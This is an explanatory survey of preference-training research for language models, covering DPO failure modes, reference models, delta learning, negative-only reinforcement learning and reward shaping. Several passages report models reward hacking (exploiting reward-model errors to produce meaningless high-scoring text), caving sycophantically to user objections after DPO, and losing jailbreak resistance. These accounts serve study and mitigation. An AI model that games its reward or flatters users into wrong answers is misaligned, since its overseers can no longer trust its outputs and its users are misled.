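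When both responses in a pair are refusals, training a separate reward model on that pair leaves the average score for refusing unchanged, provided every response has its own score. Training a model on the same pair with DPO can make it refuse less often. The experiment on this dataset was an extreme case, with small models, only unsafe prompts and mostly pairs of similar responses. DPO has improved many models on ordinary instructions, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign that displacement is often harmless for such instructions.

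### Repairs

The most direct repair is to remove the pairs that cause the problem. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses, and DPO then raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Developers can also add an imitation term, which rewards the policy for keeping good responses probable. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a term in SLiC-HF, a method from about the same time as DPO. In the refusal experiment, an imitation term prevented the fall, but filtering led to a higher refusal rate.

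Other fixes change the loss. DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor slightly below 1. With a factor of 0.75, the example's log-ratios of −1 and −3 produce a gap of only 1.25, while +1 and −1 produce 1.75, so the two outcomes no longer tie, but the policy separates the chosen and rejected responses less clearly. SquaredPO, a method from Pipano and colleagues, replaces the KL penalty with one that is lowest when a response's probability hasn't changed. In effect, each response gets its own $\beta$, which rises as that response becomes less likely. SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts.

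### When DPO and RLHF agree

With unlimited data that fits the Bradley-Terry model, the best policy for RLHF also minimises the DPO loss. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods have equivalent objectives only if every pair satisfies

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\frac{r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)}{\beta}$$

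This is the condition for the RLHF optimum to make the chosen response more likely than the rejected one. Suppose the chosen response's reward is higher by 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimum then shifts the log-odds by 5 towards the chosen response. If the rejected response is $e^7$ (about 1,100) times as likely as the chosen one under the reference model, it is still $e^2$ (about 7) times as likely at the optimum.

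The claim that the methods diverge whenever this condition fails looks too strong. DPO's derivation equates differences in reward with differences in log-ratio, which is valid whichever response the best policy favours. If many people labelled each pair, DPO's optimum would also be a shift of 5. The methods diverge because most pairs have only one label. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap grows, so it has no minimum at 5. A reward model fitted to single labels has the same weakness, but once its scores are fixed, the KL penalty gives the policy a definite optimum.

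Yang and colleagues also warn that a policy can improve on the reference model's loss while still giving the wrong answer a higher probability. If the log-probabilities start at −12 for the chosen response and −10 for the rejected one, moving them to −11.5 and −10.5 lowers the loss, but the rejected response is still 2.7 times as likely. They add that the gradient weakens as the policy approaches the correct ranking, which could leave it stuck. How much it weakens depends on $\beta$. If the reference model puts the rejected response ahead by 7 in log-odds, the pair's gradient weight falls from 0.5 to 0.33 by the time the policy gives both responses equal probability when $\beta$ is 0.1, but to 0.001 when $\beta$ is 1.

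Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation, adds constraints to the RLHF objective that favour policies that rank the chosen response above the rejected one. They report state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks. The constraints also make the reference model restrain the policy less, which is useful when the reference model is wrong but riskier when the preference label is wrong.

### Changing the strength of the reference model

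$\beta$ determines how far the log-ratios must move to represent a given preference. If labelers favour one response 73% of the time, the ideal gap between the two responses' log-ratios is $1/\beta$, which is 10 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 100 at $\beta = 0.01$. No single value works best. In Won and colleagues' tests on Arena-Hard, the best of four values was 0.1 for models trained on Magpie-Pro and 0.2 for those trained on Magpie-G27. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, searched a wider range with four other models and chose values between 0.005 and 0.05 for ordinary DPO.

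### Changing the reference model itself

Pan and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which a stronger reference model sometimes helped, provided it suited the policy. Their own method makes a suitable one from the same data. They train a policy once, use the result as a *guiding* reference model, then start again from the original policy and train it with DPO. Because the guiding reference differs from the starting policy, pairs no longer begin with equal weights. A pair gets more weight if the model learned to rank it correctly in the first round of training, and less if it didn't.

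They also tested SimPO, which uses no reference model. SimPO compares the two responses' average log-probabilities per token and requires the chosen response's average to exceed the other's by a set margin. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length.

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B, base | Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | Qwen2.5 7B, base | Qwen2.5 7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
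| Before preference training | 6.1% | 19.0% | 18.6% | 31.2% |
| DPO | 10.5% | 36.3% | 24.8% | 52.2% |
| SimPO | 13.1% | 33.8% | 34.7% | 51.7% |
| DPO guided by a DPO model | 12.5% | 39.3% | 27.4% | 53.3% |
| DPO guided by a SimPO model | 18.1% | 35.0% | 37.2% | 54.6% |

DPO with a guiding reference model scored higher than the method used to train that reference in every column of the results table. Extra training doesn't explain the gain, because a second pass of ordinary DPO lowered the Llama instruct model's score from 36.3% to 35.2%, while the guided run reached 39.3% with the same amount of compute. The guide's training data also matters. When Pan and colleagues split a dataset in half, a guide trained on the same half as the policy gave better results than one trained on the other half, though on one of the halves neither guide changed the result by more than 0.2 points.

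There is a theoretical reason to believe the weighting matters. If both rounds reached their exact optimum, the result would match one round of DPO with a smaller $\beta$. Two rounds at 0.05, for example, would equal one at 0.025. Pan and colleagues had already tuned $\beta$ for ordinary DPO over a range extending well below this, so the gain probably comes from how training proceeds rather than from a different optimum.

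The SimPO results are weaker evidence on whether DPO needs a reference model, because SimPO also changes how response length affects the loss and adds a margin. SimPO was ahead on the base models, whose training pairs differed more in length, and slightly behind on the instruct models. Won and colleagues isolated the reference model by training Mistral 7B with the ordinary DPO loss and with the same loss after deleting $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, at four values of $\beta$ on two datasets. A separate reward model scored the version with the reference model higher. Without $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the loss ignores how probable each response was before training, so training fits the policy to the preferences alone instead of using them to adjust what the model had already learned.

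A reference model can also be too narrow. Developers often apply preference training to a small model that they have *distilled*, meaning trained to imitate a larger one, and distillation tends to lose rare kinds of answer. In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, Cha and Cho (2025) compared preference training before and after distillation, using SmolLM2 models. Preference training after distillation produced substantially lower rewards and more variable results.

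Cha and Cho attribute this to the reference model, arguing that the DPO gradient vanishes on a pair when the reference model gives the chosen response almost no probability. In an ordinary run, every pair has a weight of 0.5 at the start, so the gradient can't vanish then for this reason. Their experiment changes both the starting policy and the reference model, so it supports their advice about the order of training better than their explanation. To separate the two effects, developers could start from the same distilled policy and vary only the reference model, as Pan and colleagues did with their guides.

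## Experiments that change the response on the other side of the comparison

If what a model learns from a response depends on the comparison, changing the other response in the pair should change what the model learns, even if the first response stays the same. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tests this. The hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, called the delta, even when neither is better than what the model already writes. Imitating the better response should then leave the model unchanged or make it worse, while preference training on the pair should make the model's own responses better than that response.

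### Three bold sections

Geng and colleagues chose a behaviour they could count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote 5.9 on average. The researchers trained it in several ways on answers with set numbers of sections, then counted the sections in its answers to new prompts.

| Training | Sections per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with 9 sections | 24.6 |
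| Imitating answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| Imitating answers with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Imitating three-section answers reduced the number of sections, because the model usually wrote more than three. Preferring them to two-section answers raised the number almost fourteenfold. The contrast between 81.1 and 6.1 is the clearest evidence about cause. The chosen answers had three sections in both runs, so the difference came from the number of sections in the rejected answers. The run with equal pairs also rules out the possibility that DPO adds headings regardless of the data.

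The model that wrote 81 sections was turning nearly every word into a heading, although no answer in its training pairs had more than three. A result from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, helps explain why. If chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

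The best policy equals $\pi_w$ if $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model. Otherwise it can overshoot the chosen responses by a wide margin. Suppose the number of sections follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean of 3 in chosen responses, 2 in rejected ones and 5.9 under the reference model. The best policy's mean is then $5.9 \times (3/2)^{1/\beta}$, which is 8.9 at $\beta = 1$ and 45 at $\beta = 0.2$. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels changes these to 3.9 and 0.8. If chosen and rejected responses have the same mean, the policy's mean stays at 5.9.

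In the real experiment, the paired answers had exactly three and two sections, so the formula doesn't determine what happens to an answer with 80. But training on these pairs also affects similar text outside them, and a general tendency towards more headings fits the pairs as well as a narrow preference for three does. Some of the overshoot may not come from comparison, since imitating nine-section answers produced 24.6 sections.

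### A model's own answers against weaker ones

Geng and colleagues next tested quality, which is harder to manipulate than headings. For 50,000 prompts, they paired answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with answers from a smaller 3B Llama model. They then trained the 8B model on these pairs, so no chosen answer was better than what it could already write.

| Training of the 8B model | Average over eight benchmarks |
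|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| Imitating its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, own answers preferred | 64.3 |
| DPO, weaker answers preferred | 63.2 |

The 0.4-point gain is small enough to be noise, although scores rose on seven of the eight benchmarks. The 1.1-point gap between the two label orders is better evidence, because both runs used the same texts.

Geng and colleagues found a similar result with older models' answers. They removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena. DPO on the remaining pairs raised the 3B model's average score from 57.8 to 59.0 and the 8B model's from 63.9 to 64.5. Training the models to imitate the chosen responses instead lowered their averages to 54.0 and 56.1.

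### Matching Tülu 3 with small models

The largest experiment used Tülu 3, an open model whose developers have published its training data. The developers built its preference pairs by having 22 models answer about 271,000 prompts and using GPT-4o to score the answers, at a cost of roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced the 22 models with two small ones and always labelled the larger model's answer as chosen. As a judge, GPT-4o also picked the larger model's answer in 80.5% of the pairs in their best dataset.

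| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

These averages over 11 benchmarks understate the strength of the best pair. Overall, Qwen 2.5 3B was about level with the starting model, Tülu, but on MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 63.1 to Tülu's 31.2. Tülu's rise to 42.6 on MATH may therefore come partly from ordinary learning from better answers. The Llama pair gives a cleaner test on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, because Llama 3B scored 75.7 there, about the same as Tülu's starting score of 76.0. Training Tülu to imitate Llama 3B's answers cut its score to 70.3, while training it to prefer them to Llama 1B's raised it to 81.5.

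The recipe also worked with another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which averaged 55.0 after training on the small-model pairs and 54.8 after training on its developers' preference data. Tülu gained 5.2 points with SimPO, the method without a reference model, and 6.2 with DPO.

### How good the chosen response has to be

Geng and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses from the effect of the chosen response's own quality. They built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored samples of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Tülu's average performance after training rose with the gap between chosen and rejected scores until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. The gap in the original Tülu 3 data was also above 0.55, which helps explain why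 training on much weaker pairs could work as well.

The quality of the chosen answers also mattered, but improving them added little once they were about as good as those of Tülu, the model in training. Pairs with chosen answers from Qwen 1.5B, which averaged 11.4 points below Tülu, still helped, but less than the gap between chosen and rejected answers predicted. Imitation helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than Tülu, and the gain kept growing with that model's strength. Even so, imitating the 72B model's answers helped less than DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model. However, Tülu had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on strong data, so further imitation may have had less to add.

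Preference training can make a model worse even when the chosen answers are better than the rejected ones. This happened to Tülu with two datasets that paired the 72B model's answers with those of the 32B and 14B models. During training, both the chosen and the rejected responses became less likely, which is called likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suggest this does more damage when both answers are much better than the trained model's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

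### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method of classification. Each input is a list of $d$ random numbers, and a vector $\theta^*$ determines its true label, yes or no. Each model is a vector too, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between it and $\theta^*$. Two teacher models label each input. Training moves the student model towards the better teacher's label and away from the worse teacher's, so the student learns only from inputs on which the teachers disagree.

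The average update points along $\theta_c - \theta_r$, the better teacher's vector minus the worse one's, with both scaled to length 1. Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosines of the angles that the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student make with $\theta^*$. The part of the update along $\theta^*$ is then $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive however bad both teachers are. The rest consists of the teachers' errors. Training helps if

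$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\, \langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r \rangle$$

where each $e$ is the part of a model's vector at right angles to $\theta^*$. The right side is large only if the teachers' errors reinforce the student's existing ones. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles, so this rarely happens. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of teacher pairs to help.

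The guaranteed gain can be tiny. If all the errors in that example are at right angles, the student peaks at about 80.2%. Further training then lowers this towards 57%, below both teachers. The proof explains why a strong student can learn from two weak teachers and why training has to stop in time, but it doesn't explain gains of several points in language models.

### Chosen quality or the gap?

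Pan and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the quality of the chosen response matters most. They also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. For each prompt, they used a reward model to sort five responses into tiers from best to worst, then varied either the chosen or the rejected response while holding the other's tier fixed. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with UltraFeedback prompts, compared with 12.7% before DPO.

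| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Changing the rejected response moved the result by 3 points, compared with 11 for the chosen one. Improving the chosen response also widens the quality gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects. Better chosen responses added 7 to 9 points when the gap stayed roughly constant, while a wider gap added only about 1 point when the chosen responses stayed the same.

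The two studies' results are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. Training a model to prefer low-quality responses to the worst ones still doubled its starting win rate, as the delta learning hypothesis predicts. Both studies found that widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses eventually stops helping. Pan and colleagues' smallest gaps may already have been past that point, though the two scoring scales aren't comparable. The studies still disagree about whether better chosen responses keep helping once they are as good as those of the model being trained. Part of this disagreement may come from the choice of benchmark, since Geng and colleagues averaged over 11 tests and the effect of chosen quality varies between tests. In the comparison where better chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 8.7 points, they raised the general knowledge score by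 about 3 and the GSM8K score by less than 1.

Pan and colleagues also studied a case in which the chosen responses do limit how good the policy can become. They kept good chosen responses fixed and had the current policy write the rejected ones. The gap between the two closes as the policy improves, and they prove that for small $\beta$ the updates are nearly those of imitation with a KL penalty. In their test, this form of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain imitation of the same responses. When other models write both responses, the gap doesn't close as the policy improves, so training can make the policy better than the chosen responses.

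### Reasoning models and combined gaps

Developers soon adopted the method. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, describes running DPO on high-contrast pairs after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improved the family's reasoning models more when it followed DPO than when it directly followed supervised fine-tuning.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B on preferences between solutions to maths problems. Training it to prefer a 7B model's solutions to a 3B model's, without checking the answers, worked about as well as training it to prefer correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, to DeepSeek-R1's incorrect ones. Training Nemotron to imitate the 7B model's solutions made it worse. When they kept the 3B model's solutions as the rejected ones and took the chosen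 ones from increasingly strong models, maths scores hardly changed, but science and coding scores rose steadily.

One of their results fits the hypothesis poorly. They built pairs from a single model's solutions, covering all four combinations of correct and incorrect for the preferred and rejected solutions. Training on these pairs raised Nemotron's maths score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, depending on the combination. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones worked best, but the reverse also produced a gain. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. Another possibility is that DPO on maths solutions produces some of the gain regardless of the labels, which a run with random labels could test.

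*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined several gaps by training a separate LoRA adapter on each of three pairs of small models, then merging the adapters. The merged adapter raised Qwen3-8B's average on reasoning tests by 6.8 points, 2.1 more than the best single pair. Training on all the pairs together did worse than the best single pair, and training on them one after another left the model worse than before. This suggests that the model learns partly different things from different pairs.

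### What else the gap teaches

A larger model's answers differ from a smaller one's in many ways besides quality. In Geng and colleagues' safety tests, Qwen 2.5 3B resisted jailbreaks less often than the 1.5B model, with averages of 57.6 and 71.1. Training Tülu to prefer the 3B model's answers over the 1.5B model's lowered its own average from 90.1 to 74.7. The 3B model's lower resistance can't be the whole cause, because training on the Llama pair also lowered Tülu's average, to 82.0, even though the larger Llama was more resistant than the smaller one. The original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1, so the shared prompts may be partly responsible.

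Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a stronger case in Olmo 3. In nearly half of the DPO data for its 7B instruct model, the preferred answer comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. Most of the rest uses answers from a pool of 23 models, judged by GPT-4.1. Blank and colleagues asked 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, followed each answer with a user objection such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

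| Training of Olmo 3 7B | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12% |
| DPO on the full dataset | 32% |
| DPO, Qwen3-32B preferred to Qwen3-0.6B | 35% |
| DPO, Qwen3-0.6B preferred to Qwen3-32B | 0.6% |

The last two rows use the same prompts and texts with the labels swapped, so the labels caused the difference. Qwen3-32B itself gave way 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 students trained on different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the student gave way. Imitating the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase. Six other methods that train on both good and bad responses produced at least as large an increase as DPO.

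The pairs look harmless. Only 4% of the conversations in the full dataset have more than one turn, and a search found no example of a model giving in to the user. A language model used as a judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. Under Shapira and colleagues' theory, labels like these should make agreement with false beliefs rarer. But that theory is about comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and here the behaviour appeared in a kind of conversation that the data barely contained. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible made little difference. Blank and colleagues conclude that many pairs each contribute a little to the effect. They tested one form of sycophancy in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the size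 of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

Using the same two models for every pair can also give the student a shortcut. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider a feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as bullet points. If it appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's answers and $p_r$ of the rejected model's, guessing the label from that feature alone succeeds with probability

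$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If 70% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected answers use bullet points, a guess based only on bullet points identifies the chosen answer 75% of the time, and collecting more data doesn't lower that accuracy. If the answers come from a varied pool of models, the model that uses more bullet points will sometimes write the rejected answer, which weakens the shortcut.

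Curci and colleagues rewrote the answers in a dataset of judged pairs for OLMo 2 1B, using a single pair of models for each new version. Training on the original data raised the model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the single-pair versions left it about unchanged on average. Six other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, also did worse with a single pair. In one of the datasets, formatting alone perfectly separated the chosen maths answers from the rejected ones.

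This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' success on OLMo 2 7B. Length may be part of the reason. The chosen answers in Geng and colleagues' best dataset were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, whereas in Curci and colleagues' Qwen and Gemma pairs the chosen answer was longer more than 80% of the time. But Curci and colleagues' OLMo pairs had no such bias and also did badly. The original data also differs from the single pairs in using a variety of models and a judge. To test variety alone, Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models without a judge. This improved the average for three of the four models they trained, with Gemma 2 2B's gain rising from 0.8 to 2.0 points, but the results stayed well below those from the judged data.

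### Training on only correct or only incorrect answers

Another way to change the comparison is to remove one side of it. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, did this in reinforcement learning on 7,500 maths problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem. One version trained only on the correct answers, making them more likely, and the other trained only on the incorrect answers, making them less likely. They measured Pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A high score at large $k$ requires varied answers.

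Positive-only training improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's Pass@1, but the model did worse than before training when given more than eight attempts. Negative-only training came close to PPO and GRPO at Pass@1 and generally beat them at Pass@256, although it never reinforced a correct answer. The second model, Qwen3-4B, has a "thinking" mode that solves 94.5% of the MATH test problems in one attempt, but Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. Negative-only training brought it to 94.0% and GRPO to 93.9%, while positive-only training brought no improvement.

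Positive-only training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Negative-only training gives 0 and −1, which is the same reward minus a baseline of 1. A fixed baseline doesn't change the average update, so with unlimited samples both versions would move the policy in the same direction. Zhu and colleagues' loss functions are consistent with this, because one maximises the probability of a correct answer and the other minimises the probability of an incorrect one. The different results must come from the limited number of samples and from details such as clipping and how each batch is averaged.

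Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, A and B, and the policy gives each 20% of the time and a wrong answer the other 60%. One sample changes the logits as follows.

| | A | B | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only, the policy writes A | +0.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Negative-only, the policy writes the wrong answer | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.4 |

The average push on A is +0.12 in both versions. But in positive-only training, reinforcing either A or B makes the other less likely, so the policy can settle on whichever is sampled first. Negative-only training doesn't have this effect. This fits Zhu and colleagues' measurements of entropy, or how spread out the policy's choices are. Entropy fell quickly under positive-only training and stayed close to its original level under negative-only training. The results for PPO and GRPO, whose baselines lie between those of the other two methods,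 were in between.

When training lowers the probability of an incorrect token, the other tokens gain probability in proportion to what they already had. Negative-only training therefore depends on the starting model's next most likely tokens being good. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with three starting models and compared both versions with DAPO, which uses both correct and incorrect answers.

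| Starting model | Positive-only | Negative-only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improves, but less than with both | Improves, but less than with both |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Gets worse | Gets worse |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Drops sharply, then recovers by guessing answers without reasoning | Fluctuates and drifts into garbled text |

The table describes the reward during training. Negative-only training matched DAPO at Pass@32 only on the Qwen maths model, which is similar to the model where Zhu and colleagues had their clearest success. Their finding about diversity was replicated more consistently, since positive-only training again reduced entropy and negative-only training preserved it. All these models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the tasks have answers that a program can mark right or wrong, unlike most requests used in preference training.

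Both groups ended up using both correct and incorrect answers but weighting them unequally. Zhu and colleagues got better overall results than PPO and GRPO by reducing the weight on correct answers. Tang and colleagues varied this weighting for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the model did best on held-out problems when correct answers had half the weight of incorrect ones.

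## Experiments that score outputs against reference answers

Developers can choose what a response is compared with by supplying a reference answer. Researchers have subtracted the reference's score from the response's, passed that difference through a curve, counted how many references a response beats, and measured how closely a response resembles the reference.

### Subtracting the reference's score

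Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, tested subtraction. Before reinforcement learning began, they sampled $k$ responses to each prompt from the model after supervised fine-tuning and scored them with the reward model. During training, each new response then earned

$$r_{\text{RL}}(x, y) = r(x, y) - \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} r(x, y_j^{\text{ref}})$$

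which they call a contrastive reward. A response that scores 3 earns +2 if the references average 1, and −2 if they average 5.

Subtracting the references' average score can change a reward's sign, but subtraction alone can't change the best policy under a KL penalty, because it lowers the reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount. GRPO's baseline would remove that amount anyway. But PPO's critic has to learn the typical score for each prompt, and subtracting the references' average could make that easier and the updates less noisy. Any gain from subtraction alone must come from effects like this on training.

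Shen and colleagues found gains when they trained Llama 7B with a contrastive version of PPO that used five reference answers per prompt. With GPT-4 as the judge, it won 21% of comparisons with ordinary PPO on helpfulness and lost 11%, with the rest tied. On summaries of Reddit posts, it won 39% and lost 12%. The size of the improvement depends on the judge. On HH-RLHF, one outside reward model scored the contrastive version higher on 54% of prompts, and another did so on 77%.

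The contrastive runs also changed the scale of the reward. Subtraction makes the rewards smaller, so Shen and colleagues multiplied them by $\lambda$, the running average of the original reward divided by the running average of the contrastive one. If these averages are 4 and 0.5, $\lambda$ is 8, which has the same effect on the best policy as dividing $\beta$ by 8. $\lambda$ also depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero, so adding 10 to every score would raise it from 8 to 28. Some of the gain may therefore come from stronger optimisation. Comparing the contrastive runs with ordinary PPO at several values of $\beta$ could test this.

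Their explanation is that subtraction reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0, a bad answer gets a 1 with probability $c_0$, and a good answer gets a 0 with probability $c_1$. They prove that the average contrastive reward is proportional to $1 - c_0 - c_1$. But without subtraction, a good answer gets $1 - c_1$ on average and a bad one gets $c_0$, so the gap is already $1 - c_0 - c_1$. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the contrastive reward has an advantage in this case.

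### Passing the difference through a curve

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, begin by defining a good response as one that people would prefer to the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response is good with probability $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's score. They want training to multiply each response's starting probability by this chance of being good, raised to the power $1/\beta$. Since the best policy multiplies starting probabilities by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$, the reward has to be

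$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the logarithm. Its method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward, which is the reward model's predicted chance that the response beats the reference. The table shows both rewards for a response that scores 3, and how much each would rise if it scored 4.

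| Reference's score | PAR reward | Gain from one more point | Log-sigmoid reward | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.08 |
| 3 | 0.50 | +0.23 | −0.69 | +0.38 |
| 5 | 0.12 | +0.15 | −2.13 | +0.81 |

Both curves flatten above the reference, which limits *reward hacking*. In reward hacking, the policy exploits the reward model's errors to get high scores without writing better answers. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, training on raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first's by about 10, while the log-sigmoid reward multiplies it by only 1.01. A reward model probably can't distinguish such responses reliably. In Fu and colleagues' runs, the reward model's predicted win rate against the reference tracked an outside judge's verdicts up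 to about 0.8, and the relationship weakened above that. Under PAR, a response at 0.8 can gain at most another 0.2, however high its raw score goes.

Neither curve changes which of two responses to a prompt gets the higher reward, but both can change which behaviours become more common. In the example of the user who thinks muscle turns into fat, suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 30% of corrections score 5 and the rest score 0. Corrections average 1.5, so weak optimisation of the raw scores makes agreement rarer. With PAR and a reference that scores 0, agreeing answers get a reward of 0.73 and corrections average 0.65, so agreement becomes more common. If only the reference score changes, from 0 to 3, agreeing answers get 0.12 and corrections average 0.30, so agreement becomes rarer again.

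Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with the log-sigmoid reward. For harmlessness, their references were variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, the reference was an estimate of the score that 85% of the starting model's responses to each prompt would fall below. The log-sigmoid reward produced better win rates than raw scores at every distance from the starting model, according to two judges. It also reduced list formatting and advice to consult a professional, both of which the reward models scored too highly.

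The log-sigmoid also makes it easier to combine goals. Suppose one response beats the helpfulness and harmlessness references 90% of the time each, and another beats them 45% and 99% of the time. Their raw scores have the same sum, so training on that sum would favour neither. Adding the log-sigmoid rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second, so training favours the first, more balanced response. The references act as weights, because lowering the reference for one goal makes its reward flatten sooner and shifts training towards the other.

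### Why both parts are needed

Wang and colleagues also tested the two parts of the log-sigmoid reward separately on helpfulness. Subtracting the reference's score without applying the curve didn't change performance, as the theory predicts. Applying the curve without subtraction, $\log \sigma(r)$, made performance worse than using raw scores. This effectively gives every prompt a reference score of zero, but zero has no fixed meaning on a Bradley-Terry scale. If all the answers to a prompt score above 10, the curve is almost flat and the policy gains little reward by improving, even if the answers are bad. If they all score below −10, the curve is almost a straight line and does little to limit the highest scores. Subtracting the reference's score first puts the curve's bend at a meaningful level of quality.

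Fu and colleagues likewise found that curves worked better when the reference answer's score was subtracted. In their main comparison, they trained Gemma 2 2B on UltraFeedback with PPO and tested each resulting policy against the model they had started from. PAR had a length-adjusted win rate of 70.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 47.6% for the log-sigmoid reward and 0.1% for raw scores. The policy trained on raw scores had collapsed. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one such policy wrote a string of technical words with almost no meaning.

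The log-sigmoid reward may have done worse because it has no lower limit. A response that scores 10 below the reference gets a reward of about −10, and large rewards, positive or negative, make PPO's critic harder to train. PAR's rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The 0.1% figure comes from the end of a run with a very weak KL penalty, so it exaggerates what PAR adds to a well-tuned system. Strengthening the penalty and capping the raw reward at 5 each reduced reward hacking too. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has a limited effect on the win rate of a run's best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so stopping training at the right moment matters less.

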